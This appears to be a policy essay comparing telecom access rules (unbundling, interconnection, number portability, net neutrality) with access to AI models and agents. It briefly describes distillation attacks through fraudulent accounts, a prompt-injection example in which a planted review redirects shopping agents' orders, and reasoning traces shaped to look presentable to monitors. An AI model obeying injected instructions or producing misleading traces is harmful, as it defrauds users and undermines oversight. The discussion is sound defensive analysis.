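The number of lines that entrants leased together with switching fell by two-thirds after mid-2004. Copps was right that this kind of competition depended on the rule, but entrants' overall share held up because cable companies added about five million lines. There is little sign that the companies that had leased this way built their own networks once they lost the option. The number of lines owned by entrants other than cable companies fell, partly because of mergers. When an entrant merged with an incumbent that served the same area, the FCC counted the entrant's lines as the incumbent's.

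The number of loops leased without switching hardly declined. Entrants that leased only the loop used their own switches, and the FCC still let them lease ordinary loops. This was the division of labor the Supreme Court had described, but it was much smaller in scale than the platform at its peak.

The $55 billion that entrants said they had invested is weak evidence that cheap leasing encouraged them to build their own networks, because they spent it during the dot-com boom, when investors were funding nearly every kind of telecommunications business. Incumbents invested over $100 billion in the same period, so it is hard to argue that the rules stopped them from investing. But nobody can observe what either group would have spent without the rules.

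European countries required incumbents to lease their loops for longer, and researchers have had more variation to study there. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) examined more than 70 operators in 20 countries over ten years and found that access rules reduced investment by incumbents and by the average entrant, while entrants' total investment rose because there were more of them. Both critics and defenders of unbundling can therefore find support in the study.

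*Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) studies Britain, where entrants installed their own broadband equipment in BT's exchanges and rented the wires to people's homes. This entry increased broadband adoption only in the early years, but it continued to improve service quality. Competition from cable, which did not have to share its network, increased both adoption and quality. This suggests that leasing works better when the entrant has to contribute equipment that can differentiate its service from the incumbent's.

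### Nuechterlein and Shelanski's critique

Jonathan Nuechterlein and Howard Shelanski worked at the FCC around 2000, as deputy general counsel and chief economist. In *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy* (2025), they argue that regulators spent those years trying to bring competition to a market that was about to disappear. The share of American households with a landline fell from nearly 100 percent in 1996 to about 25 percent. Nuechterlein and Shelanski attribute this decline to mobile and cable companies, which built their own networks, and hardly at all to the leasing rules.

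They argue that leasing produced a "pale substitute" for competition because an entrant could profit by reselling the incumbent's capacity without improving anything. They say it also discouraged both sides from investing and led to years of expensive litigation. They do support some access rules, including the duty to interconnect and number portability, which lets customers keep their telephone number when they change companies. They consider number portability a clear success because it removed a real obstacle at modest cost. But they would force technology companies to share assets such as data only "in very limited circumstances."

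Their account is persuasive about the platform, whose users mostly disappeared along with the rule, but less so about leased loops. Breyer's point that real competition happens in the unshared parts of a business can support leasing, because some entrants cannot offer the unshared part without renting the rest. The Supreme Court made this argument in 2002, and it is the best reply to the critique. An entrant that rents a loop can still compete by using a better switch or, as in Britain, by offering faster broadband.

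The critique also relies partly on hindsight. Cable companies could offer telephone service cheaply because they had already run wires to people's homes for television. Congress hoped they would enter the market, but at the end of 1999 they served only about 300,000 lines, and a regulator could not have been sure that they would reach eight million. According to a separate statement published with the FCC's 2003 order, line sharing would have given incumbents another reason to build fiber, because fiber would let them escape the rules on copper. That is plausible, but the FCC was already phasing out line sharing, so the idea was never fully tested.

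In *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Hundt and colleagues, 2026), Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when it wrote the first access and pricing rules, still describes them as necessary to create competition, while Mark Jamison and Adam Thierer call them the least successful part of the act. John Mayo explains in his chapter that the dispute is hard to settle because the act took effect just as the internet and mobile phones were spreading. The industry has invested more than $2 trillion since then, but nobody can say how much of that is due to the act.

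Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws a broader lesson from the act, that regulators should watch for companies that control an input others need. It proposes fair and nondiscriminatory access to models and computing power, subject to safety and national security protections. This would fit much of Nuechterlein and Shelanski's critique, since it doesn't require leasing at a regulated price. Brookings also mistakenly says that regulators must open access to AI systems before they can audit them. A regulator can demand access for its own auditors without giving competitors any.

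The case for unbundling is weaker for foundation models than it was for local telephone service in 1996. Most households then had only one telephone wire, whereas several companies have already built frontier models, and open-weight developers are close behind. Other companies also have less need for access to a model's internals to add something of their own. A startup that buys ordinary API access and builds a coding assistant is already in roughly the position of an entrant that rents a loop and supplies its own switch.

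### A hypothetical regulated price

Any rule that set the price of a model would have to decide how much of the training cost each customer should pay. Consider a hypothetical model that cost $1 billion to train and processes 500 trillion tokens a month. Leaving aside interest and the cost of running the model, the charge for training depends on how long customers keep using it:

- **Six months:** The model processes 3,000 trillion tokens, so the charge is about $0.33 per million.
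- **Eighteen months:** The model processes 9,000 trillion tokens, so the charge is about $0.11 per million.

The regulator has to choose one of these figures at the start. If it assumes eighteen months and customers leave for a better model after six, the provider recovers only a third of its $1 billion. If it assumes six months and customers stay for eighteen, they pay $3 billion for a model that cost $1 billion. Telephone regulators faced the same problem, but being wrong by a year or two mattered little for copper wire that would last a decade.

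TELRIC would make the problem worse by ignoring what the provider spent. If better methods made it possible, shortly after the model's release, to train an equally good one for $200 million, a regulator using TELRIC would base the charge on that figure, which comes to about $0.07 per million tokens over six months. The provider would then recover a fifth of its investment, even if the regulator had guessed the model's life correctly. Few companies would pay to train a frontier model on those terms unless they could keep its best uses for themselves.

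A charge of $0.11 or $0.33 is small compared with the $6 to $50 that providers were charging for a million output tokens in July 2026. At this volume, a dispute over price would probably be more about the cost of chips and the provider's profit than the cost of training. The guess about how long the model will be in use matters more for a smaller provider. If the same model processed only 10 trillion tokens a month, the charge would be about $16.67 over six months and $5.56 over eighteen.

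The regulator would also have to decide whether to count the cost of failed training runs and the research behind the model, and how to divide costs among models that came from the same work. Telephone rents are usually set for three or four years, which is longer than most models would last. A neutrality law that let the provider set its own prices would avoid all of these calculations.

### Distillation

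An entrant that rented a loop could not copy it, but a company that rents a model can copy some of what the model does through distillation. The company sends the original model, called the teacher, many questions and trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's ban on training competing models covers distillation.

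How well this works depends partly on what the teacher reveals. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Suppose a teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.06. If the copier sees only the text, it learns that the teacher chose "Canberra". If it also sees the probabilities, it learns that "Sydney" is a tempting mistake and that most other words make no sense. In the usual method, training reduces the sum

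−Σ p(t) log q(t)

over all possible tokens t, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. With text alone, p is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for every other, so each answer teaches the student less.

Providers reported large attempts at this in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may not have looked unusual on their own. Anthropic said some of the traffic came through proxy services, which resell access to Claude and can mix a copier's questions with those of ordinary customers. The same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning.

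These are the providers' own accounts, and both companies benefit from portraying competitors as copiers. The numbers do not show how much the copying improved anyone's model. A student model can learn a narrow skill, such as writing code in a certain style, from fairly few examples, but distillation does not replace the chips, engineers and other data that a frontier model needs. It can still save a competitor a lot of research, and the student model may learn the teacher model's skills without its refusals.

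### What a rule could unbundle in a model service

A provider could offer competitors five things besides ordinary answers: the raw probabilities, the full reasoning, the ability to train the model further, the model without its safety classifiers, and the parameters. All five are technically feasible. In 1996 the FCC began from the premise that incumbents had to provide whatever was feasible, but the Supreme Court rejected that premise, so a regulator would need a better reason than feasibility to require any of the five.

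Output probabilities would help a competitor's product recognize when the model was unsure, so that it could check the answer or ask a person. But sharing them would also weaken the provider's protection against distillation. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) even reports using this kind of information to recover one layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. A provider could limit the risk, with little loss to most honest customers, by rounding the probabilities and showing only the few likeliest tokens.

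**Reasoning traces**, the text a model writes while working out its answer, would let a developer find the source of a mistake. They are also excellent training material, because another model can learn the method from them as well as the result. A trace may contain dangerous details that the model leaves out of its final answer, so the provider would have to screen both. A provider that had to show traces to customers would also be tempted to train the model to write presentable ones, which might make them less reliable for monitoring what the model was doing. The summaries that Anthropic already sells avoid many of these problems.

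**Fine-tuning**, or further training on a customer's own examples, would let a legal or medical software company build something that its competitors could not get by renting the same model. Such a company would most closely resemble the entrant that supplied its own switch. The extra training can weaken the model's refusals, sometimes without the customer intending it. But the tuned model stays on the provider's machines, so the provider can inspect the examples, test the result and keep its classifiers running. Fine-tuning would be the best choice if a regulator had to open up one component.

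The model without its safety classifiers would be most useful to security firms and biology laboratories. But the provider would lose its main way of stopping a dangerous request from a customer it had already accepted, and would have to rely on the model's own refusals and on vetting customers carefully beforehand. Anthropic accepts this trade-off for the partners it approves to use Mythos 5. A legal right to the same access would let a regulator or court overrule Anthropic's judgment about who is trustworthy enough, perhaps with much less information.

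**The parameters**, if a competitor could host them, would be worth more than the other four combined. The competitor could set its own prices, guarantee its own capacity and change the model as it liked. The provider would lose control over customers and requests, as it does with an open-weight model, and a regulator would find it much harder to have the model recalled. A contract could require the host to run the same classifiers and keep the same records, but the provider would have to trust a rival to comply. Each new host would also be another place from which someone could steal the model.

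The 1996 Act let entrants install equipment in the incumbent's buildings, an arrangement called collocation. A model provider could similarly run a competitor's software on machines next to the model, which would be safer than handing over the parameters. The competitor would get faster responses and more control over its product. But the provider would have to keep that software from reaching the model's files, and the competitor might worry that the provider was studying its code.

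Under the telephone tests, a provider would probably not have to offer most of these components. Open-weight models already come with their parameters, probabilities and full reasoning, and anyone can fine-tune them. After the 1999 decision, a regulator could not ignore these alternatives just because Claude was somewhat better. A competitor would have to show that the open models' lag of about three months made its business uneconomic, which might be true of a coding tool but not of most software. A closed model's parameters are also proprietary, so they would have to meet the stricter "necessary" test.

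### Mandated access and copying

An ordinary nondiscrimination duty would make little difference to the copying that Anthropic reported in February. The developers allegedly used false accounts, and no sensible access law would protect a customer who lied about its identity. Anthropic could still check identities and close fraudulent accounts. A competitor that applied openly would be harder to stop because it might keep copying until the dispute was settled, as it might under the draft neutrality law.

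A duty to allow resale would help copiers more. Under the 1996 Act, telephone companies may not prohibit resale or impose unreasonable conditions on it, because resellers can put pressure on retail prices. A reseller of Claude would send Anthropic questions from thousands of people Anthropic could not identify, much as the proxy services did. Congress could require resellers to identify their customers and pass on enough information to trace a suspicious pattern. That would make resale less private and more expensive, but without that information the provider could only suspend the whole reseller or let the copying continue.

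Unbundling a foundation model API would make each request more useful to a company trying to copy the model. If a provider had to supply reasoning traces and full probabilities, a student model could learn as much from fewer questions, so the provider would need to detect copying sooner. A low regulated price would also make it cheaper to collect many answers. Once a company has finished distilling a model, it can stop paying for access and keep the student model. Regulators never had to account for this when setting telephone rents, because an entrant that stopped paying for a loop could no longer use it.

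## Telephone interconnection and access between AI services

Interconnection requires less than unbundling, because each company keeps its own network and only has to exchange calls with the other. Even critics of unbundling such as Nuechterlein and Shelanski support interconnection, since a telephone service is of little use if its customers can call only each other.

### Why a large network refuses a small one

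Imagine a town with 10,000 telephone subscribers. Bell serves 9,000 of them, an independent company serves the other 1,000, and nobody subscribes to both. The table gives the number of people each subscriber can call:

| | Before the networks connect | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bell subscriber | 8,999 | 9,999 |
| Independent's subscriber | 999 | 9,999 |

Suppose a telephone is worth a tenth of a cent a month for each person its owner can call. Before the networks connect, Bell's service is worth about $9 a month and the independent's about $1, so the independent has to charge $8 less to attract the same customer. After they connect, both are worth about $10, and the independent can compete on price or quality.

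Bell's subscribers also gain $1 each, but Bell loses the $8 advantage that kept them from leaving. If Bell refuses to connect and the independent fails, most of the independent's subscribers will probably move to Bell, leaving it with nearly the whole town and no competitor. Two companies with 5,000 subscribers each would be much more likely to agree to connect, because neither would have an advantage to protect. A legal duty to connect therefore matters most when the networks are unequal in size.

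AT&T accepted a limited duty in the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913, a letter to the US attorney general that averted an antitrust case. It promised to let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines, to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and to stop buying competing telephone companies without approval. It did not promise to exchange local calls with a competitor in the same town, so the 1,000 subscribers in the example could have called another city but still not their neighbors on Bell.

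Section 251(a) of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires every carrier to connect with other carriers, directly or through a third network. Section 251(c)(2) adds stricter duties for incumbents, which must connect at any technically feasible point, on nondiscriminatory terms, and with quality at least equal to what they provide to themselves.

The internet had no such rules, and its networks argued about payment. In *Transforming the Structure of Network Interconnection and Transport*, FCC economist Galbi (2000) describes one network with many home users and another that hosts websites. The hosting network might owe payment because it sends far more data than it receives, or the home users' network might owe it because its customers asked for the data. Galbi points out that a company providing a service entirely within its own network avoids this argument, which encourages companies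 to merge.

### Calls from an application to a model

A tax application that calls Claude needs only Claude's answer. Connecting Claude to Gemini would not improve that answer, and a Claude customer would receive the same service even if Google had nine times as many customers. A developer who wants to use both models can open an account with each provider, and the providers do not have to exchange anything.

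The economic argument for interconnection therefore does not apply to ordinary API calls. A startup that Anthropic turns away has lost a supplier. That may be a serious problem, but a nondiscrimination duty or antitrust law deals with it more directly than an interconnection duty would.

### Number portability and switching between models

Interconnection lets customers of a new telephone company call everyone, but it does not make changing companies easy. Customers once had to give up their number when they switched, and a plumber with a number painted on a van might have stayed with a worse company to keep that number. Section 251(b)(2) requires local telephone companies, new and old, to let customers keep their numbers when they switch, where technically feasible. When someone dials a number that has moved, the network checks a shared database for the company that now serves it.

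Lawrence suggests that interoperability between foundation models could help application developers in much the way Carterfone helped equipment makers. The practical benefit would be easier switching, so number portability is the closer comparison. What a developer can take along varies:

- **API format:** Several providers accept requests in a format that OpenAI popularized, so a simple application may need only a new address, key and model name. Features that one provider offers and another lacks still need new code.
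- **Prompts:** The text is easy to copy, but developers adjust their instructions to the habits of a particular model. If an application passes 190 of 200 tests with its old model and 170 with the new one, someone has to find out why.
- **Memory:** A provider can export saved facts about a user as text. Another model may use them differently.
- **Fine-tuning data:** Customers can reuse their training examples, but the tuned model stays on the old provider's machines, so they have to pay for the training again.

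Unlike a telephone number, a prompt may not work the same way after it moves to another provider, so a portability duty for models would ease switching less than number portability did. The duty would still be cheap. Congress could require providers to let customers export their stored prompts, memory and training examples in a documented format, and could bar providers from charging customers for leaving.

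Such a duty would hardly affect misuse prevention, since providers could keep their classifiers and account checks. A memory file might contain instructions that an attacker had planted, but the new provider could screen it like any other input. A customer banned for misuse could take its prompts to a provider that did not know about the ban, but it can already do that with a little more work.

Portability could also make it easier for regulators to have a model changed or withdrawn. If businesses can switch to another model within days, an order to withdraw the one they use does less damage, so a regulator has less reason to delay the order.

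### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

Reach matters much more for AI assistants and agents that work inside other companies' services. An AI agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks for someone, such as booking a table or buying shoes. However good the model is, the agent can't complete these tasks without access to the restaurant's booking system or the shop. In disputes over such access, AI companies are the access seekers, and the owner of the messaging app or shop decides whether to let them in.

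Meta owns WhatsApp, which has more than 37 million users in Italy, according to the country's competition authority, as reported by Il Sole 24 Ore. Businesses connect their systems to it through the WhatsApp for Business API.

Until January 2026, people could use the app to chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, according to Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's competition chief (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026).

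On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar AI developers from offering their assistants through WhatsApp's API. The ban took full effect three months later and left Meta AI as the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

Italy's competition authority acted first. In July 2025 it began investigating whether Meta was abusing a dominant position by giving Meta AI a prominent place in WhatsApp. It added the new terms to the case in November, and on December 24 it ordered Meta to suspend them. The authority's *A576* (2025) says the ban could cause "serious and irreparable harm to competition" during the investigation.

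The European Commission opened its own case that December. Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp on March 4, 2026, but charged a fee that the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta also offered a month of free access in May.

On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. The Commission based the order on findings "at first sight", so it has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest.

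Meta made three main arguments against giving its rivals free access:

- **Capacity:** Meta said chatbots strained systems that it had not designed for them, as Republic World's *WhatsApp Told to End Contractual Terms That Could Shut Rival AI Chatbots* (2025) reported. This became less convincing once Meta offered to carry the same traffic for a fee.
- **Other routes to users:** Total Telecom quotes Meta's reply that people can find chatbots in app stores, on websites and on their devices. That is a good argument about ChatGPT, which has a popular app of its own, but a weaker one about Luzia, which grew largely through WhatsApp.
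- **Price:** Meta complained that OpenAI and other large companies would get a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*.

The Commission rejected the first two arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, which summarizes the full decision published in October. It also rejected Meta's claim that letting rivals back in for a fee had restored meaningful access.

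The complaint about price is the hardest to judge, and it resembles Galbi's example. The assistant uses Meta's systems, but it answers questions that WhatsApp users choose to ask and gives them another reason to use WhatsApp. American regulators faced a similar problem when computer services began using telephone lines. Galbi recounts that the FCC decided in 1983 to treat these companies as ordinary customers, which later let internet providers buy flat-rate lines and avoid the per-minute charges that other carriers paid. Under a comparable rule for WhatsApp, Meta would charge an assistant's provider what other businesses pay for similar messages. A regulator could apply that rule without calculating Meta's costs.

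The case also depends on Meta having previously given the assistants access. The law firm Steptoe explains that under EU law, a dominant company that has never given access usually has to provide it only if competitors cannot do without it. Regulators can more easily find an abuse when the company withdraws access it gave voluntarily. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* makes a related argument based on the EU's Android Auto judgment and the fact that Meta built the business API for other companies to use.

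Restoring old terms is also easier than designing new ones. Ribera stressed that Meta did not have to build anything, only return to its earlier practice. Steptoe says the Digital Markets Act would have been a poor fit because its duty to open messaging apps benefits rival messaging services. According to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*, the Commission did use that act in July 2026 to require Google to give rival assistants equal access to Android features, with most changes due by August 2027.

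The Italian case is now closed because the Commission extended its investigation to Italy in April 2026, which ended the Italian authority's jurisdiction, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reported on June 8. The EU order could still be overturned. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. Steptoe notes that the court suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health in 2001 because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable.

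Meta has continued to remove assistants outside Europe. On December 4, 2026, it gave the Paris startup Twin 30 days to stop sending ordinary replies through WhatsApp everywhere except the European Economic Area, Türkiye and Brazil, according to *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp* (Faisal, 2026). The exceptions suggest that legal pressure matters, since Meta's technical systems and commercial interests are probably similar elsewhere.

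### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and should be able to go wherever the customer can.

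Perplexity's position resembles the Hush-A-Phone ruling, which let customers use their telephones in ways that benefited them without harming the public. But the Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fit over the mouthpiece and could do little damage, while a shopping agent can spend money, reveal an address or order the wrong item. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing when software is using an account. It also has commercial reasons to keep agents out, because it sells its own shopping assistant and earns money from advertisements that an agent may ignore.

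If Comet identifies itself, Amazon can easily block it, which gives Perplexity a reason to hide Comet's identity. A law could require agents to identify themselves and also forbid large shops from blocking them merely because they compete with the shop's own assistant, since either rule would work badly alone.

The argument for forcing Amazon to give Perplexity access is weaker than the argument for forced access in the WhatsApp case. Meta withdrew an interface it had built for other businesses, whereas Amazon built its website for human shoppers. Under the EU approach, Perplexity would probably have to prove that it could not compete without Amazon, but a shopping agent can still be useful at other stores.

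### What agent protocols standardize

Companies have developed common protocols to connect agents to other services. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A company that wants to let agents use its service runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools, such as "search flights" or "cancel booking", and the inputs each one requires. The agent's model chooses a tool, the agent's software sends the request, and the server returns the result.

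A common protocol saves a lot of work. Connecting 10 assistants to 50 services individually would take 500 connectors. If each assistant and each service supports the protocol, only 60 implementations are needed.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, lets AI agents communicate with each other. An agent publishes a card that describes its abilities, its address and how to log in. Another agent can then give it a task, follow its progress and receive the result. A travel-booking agent could use the protocol to ask a hotel's agent for a room without knowing how the hotel's software works.

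Neither protocol gives anyone a right to connect. The service owner decides whether to run a server, which tools to offer, whom to admit, how many requests to accept and what to charge. These protocols are therefore closer to a standard telephone jack than to section 251. The WhatsApp dispute illustrates the difference, since the assistants had a working interface and Meta still excluded them by changing a contract.

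An owner can also admit some agents and exclude others. In September 2026, Meta began letting AI agents set up businesses' WhatsApp chats (Hale, 2026, *You can now let AI handle the setup of your Meta WhatsApp*). Those agents help Meta's customers use its product, while Twin and Luzia compete with Meta AI.

### Voluntary standards or a duty to admit agents

Voluntary standards should be enough for most services. A small hotel that refuses booking agents loses guests to its neighbors, and it gains little by shutting out a particular AI company. A large service whose owner has a competing assistant has more to gain from shutting out rivals, as in the example of Bell and the independent.

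A duty to admit every agent would create a serious security risk. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, an attacker might post a product review with instructions for shopping agents to send the order to a different address. The shop would see a valid login and a normal purchase, with no sign that the customer had not intended it. The same attack could affect thousands of accounts within minutes.

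Telephone interconnection involved much less of this risk because a connected network could pass on a fraudulent call but could not act in the recipient's name. Testing agents in advance, as Part 68 requires for telephones, would help only partly, because an agent's behavior depends on what it reads after the test.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these drawbacks. It would apply only to dominant services that already admit other businesses, and would forbid them to remove an agent merely because it competes with their own. A service's owner could require the agent to identify itself and prove that the customer had authorized it, perhaps up to a spending limit. The owner could also limit traffic and suspend an agent immediately in an emergency, as long as it gave reasons afterward and applied the same rules to its own assistant. Small services would have no new obligations, and a regulator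 would not have to design an interface from scratch.

This duty would leave model providers' safeguards intact. When someone asks ChatGPT a question through WhatsApp, the question still goes to OpenAI, which can refuse it, log it or switch to another model. If a regulator had a model withdrawn, WhatsApp users would lose access to it too.

Safety monitoring would be harder because each company would have only part of the record. Amazon can see that an agent bought something, while the agent's provider can see the conversation that led to the purchase. To investigate a fraud, they would need to match the purchase to the conversation, so the duty should require agents to attach an identifier to each action. The companies could then exchange records about a suspicious purchase without sharing all of the customer's activity.

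## Limits on Claude Mythos and Fable, compared with hidden throttling by internet providers

Meta announced its ban on rival assistants, so the companies it excluded could complain at once. A network owner can also hold back a service secretly, as Comcast did to file-sharing programs in 2007. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model that gave weaker answers to some requests about building AI, without telling the people who asked.

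### Comcast and BitTorrent

BitTorrent is a way to distribute large files, such as films. Each person downloading a file receives pieces of it from many other users' computers while sending pieces to others. Some people used it to copy films illegally, but CBS and Twentieth Century Fox also used it to distribute their own video. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008), BitTorrent competed with Comcast, the second-largest US broadband provider, which also sold cable television and films on demand.

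When two computers exchange data over the internet, either can send a reset packet, which signals that something has gone wrong and the connection should end. Comcast's equipment sent each computer reset packets forged to look as if they came from the other. The upload stopped, and users saw what looked like an ordinary fault.

In August 2007 a Comcast spokesman denied that the company blocked or throttled anything. The Associated Press then tested connections around the country and reported in October that Comcast was interfering with file sharing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, confirmed this by comparing the packets recorded at both ends of a connection. Comcast admitted targeting the traffic but said it did so only when the network was congested. One customer found that about 40 percent of BitTorrent uploads failed at any time of day, and in July 2008 Comcast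 conceded that its system interfered with uploads whether or not the network was congested.

Comcast defended the practice as network management. The FCC was willing to assume that easing congestion was a critically important goal, but it required "a tight fit" between the goal and the method. Comcast cut off people who used BitTorrent lightly or at quiet hours, but not people who used a lot of capacity with other programs. It could instead have charged the heaviest users more or slowed them down, whatever program they used.

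The FCC ordered Comcast to disclose its practices within 30 days and stop them by the end of the year. It imposed no fine, and Comcast said it had already set itself the same deadline. *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin* (2008) compares Comcast to a post office that opens a letter, decides not to deliver it, and returns it stamped "address unknown".

### The net neutrality rules and their end

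Comcast won its appeal in *Comcast v. FCC* (2010). The FCC acknowledged that no statute expressly let it regulate how internet providers managed their networks, so it relied on its general power to take steps needed for its other duties. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC had not tied its order to any such duty, and that Congress's broad statements of policy about the internet were not enough.

In 2015 the FCC changed the legal basis for its rules by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service, subject to common-carrier law. Providers could not block or throttle lawful traffic, or take payment to give some traffic priority. The bans on blocking and throttling had an exception for reasonable network management, which had to have a mainly technical purpose. For example, a provider could filter out an attack on its network but could not slow a video service for competing with its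 own. Providers also had to disclose how they managed traffic.

The FCC repealed most of these rules in 2018, keeping a disclosure requirement, and restored the rest in April 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* explains that courts had upheld the earlier changes of classification under *Chevron*, a doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in June 2024. On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 rules, holding that broadband companies offer only an "information service" (quoted in the Free State Foundation's *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order*, 2025). Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concluded that the FCC would have no general role in regulating broadband unless Congress acted. State net neutrality laws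 remain in force.

### Why current carrier law probably does not cover model APIs

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 turned the FCC's old distinction between basic and enhanced services into two legal categories, telecommunications services and information services. A company owes common-carrier duties under the act only to the extent that it provides telecommunications services. The act defines an information service as offering a "capability for generating," storing, transforming or retrieving information via telecommunications.

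That phrase describes a model API almost exactly. A customer sends a question over the internet, and the provider's model generates an answer. Broadband was a much closer case, because an internet provider mostly carries data that other people wrote. If even broadband is an information service, a court would be unlikely to classify Claude as a telecommunications service.

The request and the answer travel over telecommunications lines, but the customer's internet provider and Anthropic's suppliers operate those lines. A future FCC could not simply reinterpret the definition, because courts no longer have to defer to its reading. It might try to regulate model APIs under its general powers, but it would face the same objection as in the Comcast case. Some doubt remains because no court has ruled on a model API.

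### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair these flaws before attackers had similar tools.

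Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

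The list included Google, which sells competing models, so Anthropic was not simply keeping Mythos from its rivals. But Google and Amazon have also invested in Anthropic, so the draft neutrality statute would treat both as affiliates and require Anthropic to have a good reason for serving them first.

European officials soon complained. *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, in The Decoder, reports that POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos in April, and only Germany's BSI confirmed talks with Anthropic. The BSI had not been able to test the model, but Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it and published an assessment. By mid-May the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access. OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the Commission, according to Schaefer (2026), *Anthropic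 shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

Schaefer reported that European banks were among the most worried because they depend on old software and on each other. Leading American banks already had access. On April 16, an Anthropic executive said British banks would get the model within a week (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). At the end of May, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said access had still not been worked out (Kutler and Weldon, *Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). American regulators heard similar concerns from banks of all sizes.

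Anthropic shared responsibility for the delay with the White House, which opposed wider access because of security concerns. Anthropic may therefore have been unable to satisfy the Europeans without a conflict with its own government.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which also estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A press report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists France, Germany, Italy and Spain among the countries.

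Access to Mythos is still selective. Mythos 5 replaced the preview model in June at less than half the price, and in September its successor, Mythos 5.1, was available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October Anthropic opened a program with three access levels that security professionals can apply to.

### Whether a refused bank is "similarly situated"

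Suppose a large French bank had asked for Mythos in April and Anthropic had refused. Under a nondiscrimination duty, the bank would compare itself with JPMorganChase. Both run payment systems whose failure could spread to other banks, and both would use the model to search their own software for flaws. If the French bank could also keep the model secure, the two banks would be similarly situated in every respect relevant to Anthropic's stated purpose.

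It would be better to treat the bank's nationality as part of Anthropic's justification than as a difference between the customers. Otherwise a provider could defeat any foreign customer's complaint by citing nationality, without showing why it made access more dangerous. Anthropic could cite the White House's objections, but informal pressure is a weaker excuse than a legal order. The draft neutrality statute makes an exception for complying with the law, and it is unclear whether an official's disapproval would count.

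Even so, Anthropic would probably have won the case in April. A company testing a dangerous product has good reason to start with about 50 customers, and any group that small leaves out many who are equally qualified. That justification weakens with time, and by September a bank that met the published requirements but still had no access would deserve a specific explanation.

Unlike JPMorganChase, a small local bank may have no staff who can handle thousands of newly discovered flaws, and it often buys its main software from a supplier. Giving Mythos to that supplier could protect many small banks at once. Broadridge, which sells software to much of the financial industry, joined the program in June.

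Anthropic does not run a bank, so it has little reason to favor one bank over another. Its choices among security companies are more worrying. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could improve their products with Mythos while other security companies waited for access. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws, so it may be turning away some of its own competitors. A nondiscrimination duty would be more useful to the excluded security companies than to banks.

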